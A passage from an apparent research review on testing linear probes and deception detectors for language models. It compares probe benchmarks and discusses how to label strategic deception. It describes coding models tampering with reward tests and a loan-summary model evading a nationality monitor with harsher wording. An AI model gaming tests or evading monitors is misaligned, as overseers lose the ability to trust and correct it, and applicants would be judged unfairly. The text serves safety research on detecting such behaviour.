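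Ideally, a model would also have learned to tamper on its own. Coding models sometimes learn during reinforcement learning to alter the tests that determine their reward. Experimenters could use a second set of tests, which the model can't reach, to find out which programs really work, and withhold the results from the detector. Smith and colleagues think this behaviour is usually closer to a learned reflex than to strategic deception, but they still consider it a useful target because researchers can specify what the detector should find.

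### The main tests compared

The table covers tests that have conflict examples and use training labels a supervisor could have. It excludes the deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues because their training data don't separate deceiving from being told to deceive. It also excludes Google's tests on Gemini because experts could label all the attacks.

| Test | Competing label | Ceiling probe | Baselines | Choices without target labels | Breadth |
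|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues, quirky models | The model's trained mistakes | Yes | The model's own answers | Layer | 12 datasets |
| Burns and colleagues, weak-to-strong probes | A weaker model's answers | Yes | Fine-tuning | Last layer throughout | Some of 22 language tasks, one image task |
| Canavan and colleagues, salient features | A professor's answer, political leaning, toxicity and others | Yes | Prompting | Neither layer nor sign | 3 datasets |
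| Roger and colleagues, tampering | Whether all measurements are positive | Yes | Fine-tuning | Training settings, but not which techniques to present | 4 datasets |
| Jayabahu, ally and rival game | The answer that the rules prescribe | Yes | None | Last layer in the main results | 1 game |
| Wang and colleagues, harmful requests | Phrasing and vocabulary | No | Prompting, word-based classifier | Threshold | 1 type of task |

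None of these tests meets every requirement. The quirky models come closest, with 12 datasets, a readable correct answer and a rule for choosing the layer. Their weakness is that the competing label is a set of mistakes that a small amount of fine-tuning attached to a name. Canavan and colleagues used more natural competing labels, but did not measure their salience independently. No test in the table uses people's mistaken beliefs as the competing label, although that label matters most to the original argument.

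### How to read the results

If a probe fails on conflict examples while the ceiling probe scores well, the activations contain the answer in a readable form, but training picked out something else. This is direct evidence for the narrow claim, at least for that competing label. An AUROC near 0, like Jayabahu's, suggests that the probe followed the competing label, and one near 0.5 means that it followed neither label consistently. A conclusion about linear probes in particular would also require a baseline that succeeds with the same labels. The ceiling probe might itself have used a shortcut in the target data, so its score should hold up on a second set of examples collected in another way.

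A probe's failure is not evidence about generalisation if the ceiling probe also does badly, because the model may lack the answer, may not represent it linearly, or may not have computed it by the layer being probed. For example, when Jayabahu's model had to infer the bit, even the ceiling probe worked only at later layers, so a test at layer 10 alone would not have measured generalisation.

Many published failures don't include enough detail to tell whether the model had lost the information or the probe had followed something else. For example, Jayabahu cites an experiment in which probes' average AUROC on other domains fell to 0.376 after reward training that never targeted the probes. That number alone is consistent with either explanation.

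If a test has no examples where truth and popular belief conflict, success on it shows that a probe is robust to one kind of change, such as a new topic or a longer conversation. That is useful to a developer who expects that change. But it isn't evidence that the probe tracks truth rather than popular belief, even if the probe succeeds on many topics.

A probe that succeeds on conflict examples isn't simply tracking the competing label they were built to expose, but it may be tracking another. For example, a probe whose output doesn't depend on a professor's opinion could still follow a misconception that the professor doesn't share. Nobody can list every property that might agree with the training labels, so confidence in a probe should grow with the number and salience of the competing labels that have been ruled out. Even then, the evidence only shows what information the probe uses,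 and the model may not use the same information to choose its answers.

### When nobody knows what the model believes

All of this assumes the experimenters have correct labels to score the probe against. They can look up whether a factual statement is true. A deception detector is harder to test, because the intended label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to accomplish something, and argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label.

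One difficulty is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex, like an opossum playing dead, rather than an attempt to influence what someone believes, like a poker player's bluff. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been concealing its reasons, or it may just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. To tell which, researchers would have to vary what the model can infer about the monitor and see whether its behaviour changes.

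Role-play causes similar trouble. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of its posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and most models rated most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. This is only suggestive, because asking the question may have drawn attention to the artificiality.

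A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt said that Gemini was Qwen, a different company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, Gemini almost always gave its real identity when told to stop role-playing. If the first prompt changed the model's belief, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a detector that did not flag it was correct.

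Wrong labels distort every number in a test, including the ceiling. Suppose 30 of 100 responses labelled deceptive are role-play with no intent to mislead. A perfect detector that scores role-play like honest text would have an AUROC of only 0.85, while a probe that detected deceptive-sounding prompts might score 1.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem:

- Researchers could look for statements the model knows to be false, whatever its intentions. These are easier to elicit, but the label still depends on the model's beliefs.
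- They could label a response deceptive when the model's written reasoning says so. This is fairly reliable for current models, but it labels all unwritten deception as honest. Deception and written admission then coincide throughout the data, so the test has no conflict examples for that pair.
- They could train a false belief into a model. The training sometimes fails, and a model that has also learned to hide the belief can't confirm it when asked. Beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender, are easier to check.
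- They could study agents, whose actions may contradict what they say. Natural behaviour has more possible explanations, though, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple deception work on strategic deception, though they don't predict that the detectors will fail. This is a reason to begin with factual errors and measurement tampering, where the label is a fact about the world that experimenters can arrange to know. Success there would show that training on ambiguous labels can work, but not that a probe detects intentions.

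### Whether probes only postpone the work

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards methods that researchers judge by their results on proxy tasks. Probes suit this approach because a developer can train one without understanding how the model works. In *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, Gerard Boxo objects that validating the probe still requires that understanding. Labelling deception may require knowledge of the model's internal state. Prompting a model to deceive can leave traces of the prompt, which the probe may detect instead of deception.

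According to Boxo, researchers who train a model to deceive must show that it misbehaves for the intended reason. They also need to know what scores the probe gives harmless models, and those scores may shift with the training method or the length and style of the output. Boxo has no such objection to probes for jailbreaks, where people can judge the text itself, and accepts that extensive tests of behaviour might be enough for deception too.

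One reply to the post questions whether mechanistic understanding would remove the need to check against behaviour, since explanations of a model's internals are currently lossy and researchers often label its features by looking at the texts that activate them. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, likewise consider reading beliefs off internal representations too fragile and want interpretability grounded in behaviour. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* adds that an alarm from a deception probe would not persuade enough people to take strong action, even if the method had good support.

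Boxo is right that a probe can be easy to train and still take a lot of work to validate, but the reply shows that the alternatives require the same work. How much validation a probe needs depends on its use. The reply argues that a developer who uses probes to block or resample the riskiest actions needs neither a mechanistic account nor a full behavioural evaluation. Testing a probe on models trained to misbehave and then deploying it, with no way to check that it still works, is "obviously scary, but probably reduces risk on the margin". That defence applies when a probe is added to other safeguards, but not when a developer treats the absence of a flag as evidence that a model is honest, or would have to halt a deployment because the probe flagged something.
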